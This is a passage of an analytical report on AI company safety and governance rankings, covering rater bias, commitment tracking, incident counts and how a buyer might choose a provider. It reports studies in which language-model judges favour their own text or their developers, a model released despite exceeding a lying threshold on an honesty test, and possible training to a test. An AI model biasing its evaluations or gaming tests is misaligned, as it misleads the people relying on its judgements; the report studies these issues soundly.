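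*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. As models were trained to recognise their own text better, they preferred it more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers a simpler explanation. Compared with people, models gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it, and a model can usually predict its own text easily. Under either explanation, a safety framework that a company drafted with its own model could get a higher mark from that model than from a human reader, even with the company's name removed.

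Preference for a developer threatens a ranking of companies more directly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports five studies with about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models tended to pair positive words with their own names, their developers and their developers' chief executives, and negative words with competitors.

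The preference vanished when the researchers reached the models through an API, the connection that programmers use. Models often failed to identify themselves correctly there, so the researchers could tell a model either its true identity or that it was a competitor's model. The preference matched the identity they assigned. It also appeared in more practical decisions, including assessments of job candidates and security software proposals linked to the model or its developer.

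The result with assigned identities is strong evidence that a model's supposed identity affects its preference, because the same model changed its preference when only that identity changed. It also suggests that a ranker should not use an ordinary chat window, where hidden instructions often include the model's name. But pairing words is very different from marking a safety framework against a written scale, and newer models may behave differently. The studies give a ranker good reason to test for the problem, but they do not show how many points it would add to a governance score.

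An AI model can also affect a ranking before anyone gives a score. The agent that helped the transparency team search for evidence was built on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it covered. People checked the agent's findings and decided the scores, which protects against irrelevant or misread documents. Their review protects less against the agent searching more thoroughly for one company than for another, because reviewers cannot check documents the agent never found. The team's own manual search would have filled only some of those gaps.

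There is no evidence that the agent favoured Anthropic, but Anthropic finished only five points ahead of Google, so a modest difference in how the agent searched for each developer could change the order. The team could check for bias by comparing how much the agent added for Anthropic and for each of the other five, and by repeating the search with an agent built on another developer's model.

### Testing an AI rater

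The easiest way to test a model for bias toward particular companies is to change the names. The ranker takes passages from several companies' documents, removes product names and other obvious clues, and has the model score each passage twice under different company names. Any consistent difference comes from the name. With 100 passages, and differences that have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, the average difference has a standard error of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. The test can reliably detect a name effect of about 4 points or more. Scoring the passages a third time with no name shows whether one company's name raises scores or the other's lowers them.

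Changing the names will not reveal a preference for a familiar style of writing. For that, a ranker needs models from different developers. Suppose that one model made by Company A and another made by Company B score both companies' safety frameworks:

| | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| B's model | 52 | 56 | −4 |

If each model inflates its own developer's position by the same amount, A's lead is the true lead plus the bias in the first row, and the true lead minus the bias in the second:

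true lead + bias = 10

true lead − bias = −4

Suppose company A's model puts A ahead of company B by 10 points, while B's model puts B ahead by 4. If each model favors its own company by the same amount, A's true lead is 3 points and the bias is 7. Equal bias is a doubtful assumption, so the ranker should add a model from a third company. If that model also gives A a lead of about 3 points, the estimate looks reasonable. If it gives A a lead of 10, B's model is probably the biased one.

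Averaging the scores of several models reduces the influence of any one developer, but it does not remove errors that all the models share. They may all score long, confidently worded documents too highly, for example, or contain more information about American companies than Chinese ones. People should therefore score a random sample of the same passages without seeing the models' scores. The ranker should then check whether the gap between the human and AI scores differs from company to company. If a model scores its own developer 8 points too high and everyone else 2 points too high, the developer gains 6 points on every competitor. The ranker should then not use that model to score its developer.

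## Checking a governance ranking against other ratings and events

A governance ranking can be a poor guide to how companies behave even if its scorers are careful and have no conflicts of interest. Outsiders can check a ranking against other ratings, the promises companies kept or broke, and the harm their products caused. The main governance rankings agree fairly well about which companies belong near the top. There is much less evidence that a high score predicts kept promises, and almost none that it predicts less harm.

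### Why two ratings disagree about Meta

SaferAI's rating gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Ratings of corporate sustainability, which cover a company's environmental, social and governance record, disagree in similar ways. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, and only 0.30 for the governance part alone. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is clearly defined as the probability of default, while sustainability has no clear definition.

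Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** one agency counts something, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Measurement:** both agencies count the same thing but judge it differently. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits.
- **Weight:** the agencies give the same thing different importance.

To measure each source of disagreement, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall rating from its category scores. Different scores in shared categories (measurement) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, categories that only one agency covered (scope) for 38%, and different weights in shared categories (weight) for 6%.

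SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both rate only six of the same companies, too few to repeat these statistics, but their published scores allow a rough version for Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scores 1 point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating and 15 points lower in AI Lab Watch's, which leaves a 16-point difference between the ratings to explain.

The weights given to each category explain little of the difference. In SaferAI's rating, Meta leads Google DeepMind by 1 point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 3 on governance, and trails by 7 on treating them. Counting only treatment would put Google DeepMind just 7 points ahead. Doubling the weight of treatment, a more reasonable change, would put it about 1 point ahead.

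The difference in scope explains more. SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, so it leaves out whole subjects that AI Lab Watch covers, such as planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for that planning. If planning made up a fifth of the total, it would account for about 5 of the 16 points.

Measurement probably plays some part too. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators, but it gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The panel may have read the evidence differently, but both companies have also revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them.

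When two ratings disagree because they differ in scope, both can be right, and a reader can choose the one that covers the right subject. A disagreement about measurement is more worrying, because two raters looked at the same practice and reached different conclusions.

### When agreement counts as confirmation

The institute's July 2026 ranking and the 2025 transparency index have eight companies in common:

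| Company | Rank in safety index | Rank in transparency index | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba (Cloud) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. Two unrelated orders of eight companies would agree at least this closely less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek accounts for half of the 18. A likely reason is that the two rankings differ in scope, since DeepSeek discloses about as much as Meta but has no safety framework.

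The two rankings describe different periods. The transparency index covers companies' practices in 2025, while the institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. A company's rank can change in that time. Meta, for example, rose from sixth to fourth between the institute's December and July editions.

A second rating can also help test a company's objection to the first. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complains that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. But Mistral scored only 18 out of 100 on the transparency index, which gives credit for openness, so its low place in the safety index is unlikely to be just a penalty for being open.

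SaferAI's rating and the safety index agree even more closely. Five companies appear in both, and only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a coefficient of 0.90. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than the 0.79, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for one of the six domains. If SaferAI overlooked a document or misunderstood a clause, the panel could easily repeat the mistake. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in its Existential Safety domain.

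Removing the shared domain, Safety Frameworks, partly corrects for the overlap. The other five domains still put the five companies in the same order, so the coefficient stays at 0.90. The shared evidence therefore did not produce the agreement by itself, unless it also influenced how the graders saw the companies in other domains. Even raters who don't use each other's evidence mostly read the same public documents, so disclosure bias can make them all wrong in the same direction.

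### Whether companies keep their promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

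These results seem to support SaferAI's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for the eight companies in both. But Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company had published evidence, so their study measures disclosure as well as conduct. Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they make no models that produce audio or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

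The scoring also left more room for judgement than the transparency index's did, with two scorers agreeing on 76% of the points, compared with 89% for the index. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public information doesn't show whether the commitment changed what a company did.

Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House commitments study and the transparency index, but the two studies rank their six shared companies very differently (the correlation is about −0.26). IBM came first of the six for transparency but last on the commitments. The studies cover different subjects, so a company that discloses a lot about its training data may still have published little about how it tests for dangerous abilities.

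Other promises are easier to check. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. xAI published one, but released Grok 4 without the promised model card. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cybersecurity test results exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds. According to Stanford HAI, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

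The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, has collected disputes about whether companies followed their frameworks. These three come from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*:

| Company | Its own rule | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level, with measures that its safety report said might not meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule applied only to models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
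| Google | Evaluate any update that brings a material increase in performance | Released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode and pointed to tests of an earlier model | It had done additional tests, which confirmed that the model was safe |
| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the rule did not apply |

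xAI's case is the clearest because its rule contained a number. The other two depend on what "material" means or when a safeguard applies, and no independent body could settle them before release. A very vague rule is almost impossible to break, so someone who counted only proven breaches would favour companies that write vague rules. Bengio and colleagues also point out that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standard external audits.

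### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also change a rule before the rule becomes inconvenient. The institute says four companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and those four rank highest in its own index. This does not mean that lower-ranked companies are more reliable, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework to weaken.

Anthropic's change had the most public explanation. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. If the pressure was real,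 the strict commitment could still have made Anthropic's risk assessments less honest, and a rater who rewards strict commitments should account for that.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company described the changes in its own account of the revision. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. When companies published an account, they failed to clearly identify 64% of all material changes. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard that gave credit for mentioning the general type of commitment.

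Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially ("e.g. 2x") relative to 2020–2024. It replaced this with a vague reference to historical rates and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

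Zhu's counts make it possible to check whether a high score from SaferAI predicts that a company will leave its commitments alone:

| Company | SaferAI's score in 2025 | Commitments before a later revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| Meta | 21% | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 40 | 9 | 23% |
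| xAI | 16% | 48 | 24 | 50% |

Among these five providers, a higher SaferAI score did not go with a smaller share of commitments weakened. The rank correlation is −0.10, where a positive value would mean that higher-scoring providers weakened a smaller share. The xAI row covers the revision from December 2025 to June 2026, but SaferAI had scored the August 2025 version. Between August and December, xAI weakened only one of its 43 commitments. If the table used that earlier revision instead, the correlation would be −0.70.

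Five companies are too few to show that high scores make later weakening more likely. Strong commitments can also be weakened more than weak ones, and a weakened policy can still be stronger than a rival's unchanged one. The institute's panel reviewed Anthropic's framework after the revision and still gave it the highest grade of the nine. SaferAI's score was therefore a reasonable guide to which framework would remain the most detailed, but not to whether Anthropic would keep the commitments in it.

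Zhu's figures warrant some caution because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic's framework had the largest share of weakened commitments in the table, although one might expect errors in Anthropic's favour because it makes Claude. Zhu reports that other Claude models disagreed mainly about how clearly a company had announced a change, and much less about whether the change weakened a commitment.

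### Incidents as a test of a ranking

Testing the safety index's scores against harm is difficult, partly because the index already includes an indicator for serious incidents. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes a fall in the previous edition's Current Harms scores partly to incidents involving ChatGPT. A grade that fell after an incident did not predict it, so a fair test has to leave out the Current Harms domain or use only events after the evidence cutoff.

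Harm is also hard to interpret. For example, the Future of Life Institute's panel considered two cases involving the companies in first and second place. Reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. They also pointed to the case of Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company removed safeguards over time.

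Neither case shows that the two companies manage risk worse than those ranked below them. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in one military strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used, so the model's contribution is unclear. The family's claims against OpenAI are allegations, and a very popular chatbot will attract more complaints than an equally safe one that few people use. Test results can mislead too. If testers switched off a model's safeguards and it then attacked other computers, the result would be better evidence about the model than about the company's protections.

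Ranking providers by their number of incidents would put DeepSeek and Mistral among the safest, even though they have the two lowest overall scores. The Future of Life Institute's summary of current harms describes cases involving the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba. It mentions no comparable case at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral, though it notes US allegations that Z.ai and DeepSeek have military ties.

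The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = number of users × incidents per user × share that becomes public

Suppose Company A has 500 million users and causes 0.2 serious incidents a year per million users, or 100 in total. Half become public, so there are 50 reports. Company B has 20 million users and causes 2 serious incidents a year per million users, or 40 in total. Only a tenth become public, so there are 4 reports. A has 12.5 times as many reports as B, although B causes ten times as many serious incidents per user.

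Good governance can make more incidents public, so a company that does nothing to find or report problems may look safer. Outside testers find problems, bug bounties pay people to report them, and whistleblowing policies help employees speak up. The institute praises OpenAI for publishing regular reports on malicious uses of its systems, and each of those reports adds to the number of known incidents.

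A better study would fix each company's governance score on a set date, leaving out anything based on past incidents, and then record harm over the next two years. The same outside testers would spend equal time on each company's models, and researchers would survey random samples of users about serious harm, so that harm had an equal chance of being detected at each company. People who did not know the scores would judge how severe each incident was and whether the product contributed to it. The researchers would then divide each company's number of incidents by how much people used its models, and compare companies whose models have similar capabilities.

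Even then, nine companies would be a small sample, and only a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could learn more by following the same companies through several editions to see whether incidents per user fell after a company improved its practices. The safety index suits this because it appears twice a year and its indicators change little. The incident reports that new state laws require could also make incident counts more comparable.

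### How companies respond to being rated

The best evidence that ratings change companies' behaviour comes from the transparency index. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some also set up internal processes for preparing the reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and the index almost certainly caused some of this improvement, since much of the information had not been public before.

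The average score then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores that year.

There is less evidence for the safety index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and said that more than half of the companies now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and participation has not grown recently. Five of eight companies answered in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026, when xAI dropped out.

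Ratings can also influence companies by helping people who put pressure on them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that scores technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information to use in their campaigns.

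The same pressure may encourage companies to write documents for the raters. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive may "hit the target" a rating sets but "miss the point" of improving the company. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading model developers. Those companies may have better practices, but ambitious promises are also easier to make for a company that is unlikely to build a model dangerous enough to trigger them.

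Companies may also write to fit legal requirements. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it. Zhu notes that the section on updates follows the law's wording almost exactly. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. The evidence is mixed because the framework also promises a list of changes that the law does not require.

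After setting its own limit of 50% on MASK, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The score cannot show whether xAI made the model more honest in general or just trained it to do better on that test. A rater can check by keeping some questions secret. If a company's model improves on the published questions but not on similar secret ones, the company is probably training for the test.

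## Using both rankings to choose a provider

An organisation choosing an AI provider can use both kinds of ranking without combining them into one score. It can reject providers that fail its minimum conditions, then compare the rest on capability and governance separately. Published rankings are mainly useful for making a shortlist, because they don't measure performance on the organisation's own tasks or cover the terms of its contract.

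The procedure has six steps:

1. State the use, and the harm the organisation most fears from it.
2. Set minimum conditions that follow from that harm, and reject any provider that fails one.
3. Test the remaining models on the organisation's own tasks.
4. Plot the remaining providers on two axes, capability and governance.
5. Discard any provider that another clearly beats on both axes.
6. Choose among the rest, and record the reason.

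### Four providers and one insurer

Suppose a health insurer wants a model to read the 40,000 claims it handles each year and draft decisions for its staff to approve. The insurer most fears that customers' medical details will leak or end up in a model's training data, so it sets three minimum conditions. The provider must agree not to train on the insurer's data, must delete that data within 30 days, and must hold a current security certificate from an independent auditor.

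The insurer's staff collect 200 past claims with known correct outcomes. They also score each provider on 20 governance practices, each worth up to five points. The table shows results for all four invented providers, including one that step 2 would have removed before testing.

| Provider | Claims handled correctly | Governance score | Average of the two | Minimum conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
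| Alder | 94% | 66 | 80 | Fails: trains on customer data |
| Birch | 84% | 62 | 73 | Passes |
| Cedar | 81% | 74 | 77.5 | Passes |
| Elm | 65% | 58 | 61.5 | Passes |

Alder has the best average, although it trains on customer data, which is what the insurer fears. This lowers its governance score by at most five points, and its average by at most 2.5. Its 13-point lead over Cedar on claims adds 6.5 points to its average relative to Cedar's.

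Giving governance more weight would not solve the problem. Cedar overtakes Alder once governance counts for more than about 62% of the total, but only because Alder's other practices are mediocre. If Alder scored 80 on governance, it would beat Cedar on both capability and governance, so no weighting would put Cedar first. The insurer doesn't want strength elsewhere to make up for this failure.

Ali and colleagues propose the same order of work for banks buying AI agents, and write that "no capability score should compensate for a failed authorisation control". Their pass-or-fail conditions include correct access permissions, complete records of what the agent did, resistance to planted instructions, and data storage in the right country. The method is still a proposal, because the bank they studied had scored only capability.

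Minimum conditions also have a drawback, because together they can exclude most providers. If six conditions each exclude a fifth of providers independently, only about a quarter pass all six. A buyer should therefore keep the list short and name the harm each condition is meant to prevent. If no provider passes, the buyer can openly relax a condition or decide not to buy.

The conditions also depend on the use. If the insurer only wanted summaries of published medical research, Alder's training policy would hardly matter. Alder would then be a strong candidate, provided it did as well on that task.

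### A three-point lead on 200 claims

With Alder eliminated, Cedar beats Elm by 16 points on both claims and governance, so the insurer discards Elm. That leaves Birch, which is three points ahead on claims, and Cedar, which is 12 points ahead on governance.

Birch's lead is six claims out of 200. Because both models worked on the same claims, only the claims on which they differ can separate them:

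| | Cedar correct | Cedar wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birch correct | 150 | 18 |
| Birch wrong | 12 | 20 |

If the two models were equally good, each of the 30 claims on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The 95% interval for Birch's lead runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so Cedar may well be the better model. If the models kept differing at this rate, the insurer would need about 640 claims to distinguish a three-point lead from chance.

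Testing each claim only once can also miss unreliable behaviour. Ali and colleagues recommend repeated runs, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. They also suggest dividing the total cost by the number of successes. At $1 per attempt, a model that is right 80% of the time costs $1.25 per correct result.

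Ali and colleagues also advise buyers to run the tests themselves instead of relying on a supplier's demonstration. Buyers should test a fixed version of the model and repeat the tests when the version changes.

### Recording the final trade-off

The governance scores also contain error. Suppose two staff members scored each provider separately and their totals never differed by more than four points. Cedar's 12-point lead is then unlikely to be due to scoring error, while Birch's lead on claims could easily be luck, so the insurer chooses Cedar.

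The choice would be harder if a larger test confirmed Birch's three-point lead. Over 40,000 claims, Birch would get 1,200 more right than Cedar. If each mistake costs $50 of staff time, choosing Cedar would cost an extra $60,000 a year, and the insurer would have to decide whether Cedar's better practices are worth that much.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give a formula that can help:

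risk-adjusted value = expected value − λ × standard deviation

Here λ (lambda) measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the insurer estimates that the yearly value of using each provider has a standard deviation of $200,000 for Birch and $80,000 for Cedar, because an expensive data leak is more likely at Birch. Cedar is the better choice if λ × $120,000 is more than $60,000, that is, if λ is above 0.5.

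The two standard deviations would be little more than guesses, and there is hardly any evidence that a higher governance score means fewer incidents. Tomei and colleagues also warn that the formula can miss fines and legal liability. The formula is useful mainly because the insurer has to write down what it believes about each provider, so others can dispute a particular number.

Ferrario (2026), in *A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance*, argues that organisations should document judgements about trust so that others can contest them. The insurer's record could fit on a page and should list the person who decided, the model version, the scores and their margins, the reason for preferring Cedar, and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a change in Cedar's data policy.

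### What a public safety grade leaves unanswered

A buyer can't use a published safety grade to answer questions about its own contract and data, even when some of the grade's indicators relate to privacy or security.

| Subject | What the buyer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Data retention | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers, and what exceptions it makes |
| Training | Whether the provider trains on customers' data, and whether a customer must opt out |
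| Security certification | Which products the certificate covers, and when it expires |
| Contract terms | Who pays for harm, and how much notice the provider gives before changing the terms |
| Continuity of service | How long the model will stay available, and what the buyer can switch to |
| Cloud or reseller | Which companies handle the data on the way to the model, and whose terms apply |

Contract terms are often negotiable. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI companies have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up sales. Continuity of service is harder to secure by contract because a government can intervene, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable 5. A buyer can reduce this risk by testing a second provider in advance.

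eWeek advises buyers to ask as well for current test results, independent testing where it exists, procedures for responding to incidents, and an explanation of any important change to a safety commitment. Banks and other regulated firms have further duties. Ali and colleagues cite the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU's AI Act. They note that no public benchmark addresses the resulting obligations on model risk, auditability and accountability. A bank therefore has to turn its regulator's requirements into minimum conditions of its own.

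Resellers are the easiest part of the chain to overlook. OpenRouter gives customers a single connection to many models and passes customers' prompts to hosts, the companies that run those models. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses or fake login details, so any later use of these showed that someone had read the prompt. Dragos reported that intruders had got into at least three hosts, and that none of the three knew until Dragos contacted them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*).

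Some customers had chosen "zero data retention", a setting under which a host should not routinely store prompts. Dragos found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened the secret addresses in about two thirds of the prompts sent to its models with either this setting or a ban on data collection. TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* reports that this happened even with prompts sent to American hosts that resell the laboratory's models. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that a privacy setting does not help when an attacker is already inside the provider's systems.

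OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the entry points through which hosts offer particular models. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It had not named the three hosts by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

Two customers can therefore use the same model and face very different risks, even though the developer's governance grade is the same for both. A buyer can copy Dragos's method on a small scale by planting fake credentials in its own test prompts. If someone uses them, the buyer learns that its prompts were exposed. If nobody does, a host may still have stored the prompts.

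A model's behaviour can also depend on the service a customer uses to reach it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December to help buyers choose models. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs downloadable models without safety filters, so a customer who uses another cloud service with different filters may get different results. It leaves out data privacy for now because the right response depends heavily on context.

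### The Cybernews ranking of 500 companies

Cybernews, a technology news site, published its AI Trustworthiness Ranking in 2026. The ranking scores 500 companies from 36 countries between 0 and 100 on security, data privacy, organisational transparency and public perception. Companies that score 75 or more earn the title "AI Trustworthiness Leader". Google ranked first, for Gemini.

The Cybernews ranking covers subjects closer to a buyer's needs than the safety index does, but its evidence is thin. Public reviews make up 35% of the score, according to Orosa's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*. Security makes up 20% and is based on three checks: whether the company has a bug bounty, a common security certification (ISO 27001 or SOC 2), and a web page about trust.

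With these weights, a company that fails all three security checks can still score 80 and become a "Leader", while a company with no points for public reviews can score at most 65, which is too low to become one. A buyer that handles medical records would probably want the security checks to count for more than the reviews.

The privacy score has a similar weakness. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, Cybernews reviewed how clearly each privacy policy describes the collection, sharing, use and retention of data. A company like Alder could presumably score well by stating clearly that it trains on everything customers type. Nine of the top ten companies got a perfect 100 for privacy, which shows that they explain their practices well, but a particular buyer may still find those practices unacceptable.

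Larger companies also tended to score higher. Those with up to ten employees averaged 56, and those with more than 5,000 averaged 82. Large companies may be more careful, but they can also afford a certification and attract reviews more easily. A buyer that draws its shortlist from the "Leaders" could therefore miss a small supplier with good practices.

Cybernews's most useful finding is that 63% of the companies, or about 315, don't clearly disclose whether they train on user data, and about 65% don't clearly state how long they keep it. ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure* sensibly recommends using the ranking to build a shortlist, then getting a written answer from each company about whether it trains on user data. For the insurer, that answer would decide whether a company meets a minimum condition.

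It is less clear who pays for the ranking. Mediatech owns Cybernews and employs two of the four members of the ranking's advisory board. Orosa, ContentGrip, Electronic Specifier and Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* do not name a source of funding. The Cybernews page for an unrelated article, Walsh (2025), *NATO chief rushes AI adoption in warfare*, carries advertisements, partner content and product recommendations, including a guide to the best AI website builders. Lovable, which came tenth in the ranking, sells an AI tool for building websites and apps.

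None of this shows that money affected a score, but a reader needs to know whether any ranked company advertises on the site or pays it a commission. Which?, a British consumer organisation, discloses similar information in *Our statement of editorial independence*. It states that its funding comes mainly from members' subscriptions, and that it also charges companies to use its endorsement logos and earns money from affiliate links.

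### The argument for a single score

Many buyers don't have the time or staff to test four models on 200 claims. A rough grade is better than choosing by price or by whichever product employees already use, as a small firm without a security team might otherwise do. A fixed rule such as "buy nothing below a B" also treats every department alike and makes it harder for managers to make exceptions for products they have already chosen.

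The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, built its RiskRubric grades for such buyers. At launch, it gave more than 40 models a one-page report card each, with an overall grade from A to F and separate grades for qualities such as security and privacy. It planned to update the grades every month.

Combining measures can also make a score more accurate. Artificial Analysis combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Both measures describe the same skill, and neither is very informative on its own.

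Capability and data protection are separate qualities, though, and the insurer's example shows what can happen when a buyer averages them. A combined score can also change while the product stays the same. The Cloud Security Alliance has since replaced RiskRubric's "Reputation" category, worth 5%, with one worth 16% for whether a service stays within its scope, because the old category mixed a company's record with its model's behaviour. Suppose a model scores 80 in all the old categories but 30 in the new one. Its total would fall from 80 to 72, and a firm that requires a score above 75 would have to drop it. The new category is probably an improvement, but a firm that looked only at the total would not know why its approved supplier had failed.

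Busy buyers can use a simple rule instead of a blended score. They can reject any provider that fails a minimum condition, keep those whose capability scores are within the margin of error of the highest remaining score, and choose the provider with the best governance score from that group. Under this rule, the insurer would choose Cedar. A firm that can't run its own tests can use published capability scores, as long as it gets answers about its minimum conditions directly from the providers.

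### A checklist for judging a published ranking

A buyer should use a ranking with several warning signs only to find providers for a shortlist, but a single warning sign is no reason to ignore a ranking.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What does it rank: models, companies' practices, or danger? | The title promises "safety" or "trust", but the indicators measure something narrower |
| Which companies are missing, and why? | A company can avoid a bad score by publishing nothing |
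| How old is the evidence? | It gives no cut-off date or model versions |
| Where does the evidence come from? | It relies on companies' own statements or on public reviews |
| What happens to missing answers? | A company's score rises when it withholds information |
| Would a more capable model raise the governance score by itself? | Safety benchmarks carry much of the weight |
| Can readers recalculate the result? | The weights or the separate scores are secret |
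| Are the gaps larger than the likely error? | It lists exact ranks without margins |
| Did independent scorers agree? | It reports no measure of agreement |
| Who pays, and who has ties to the companies? | It doesn't disclose funding, commissions or past work for them |
| Has anyone compared it with other ratings or later events? | The only support for it comes from its publisher |
| Could a provider fail the buyer's minimum conditions and still rank high? | It publishes only a total |
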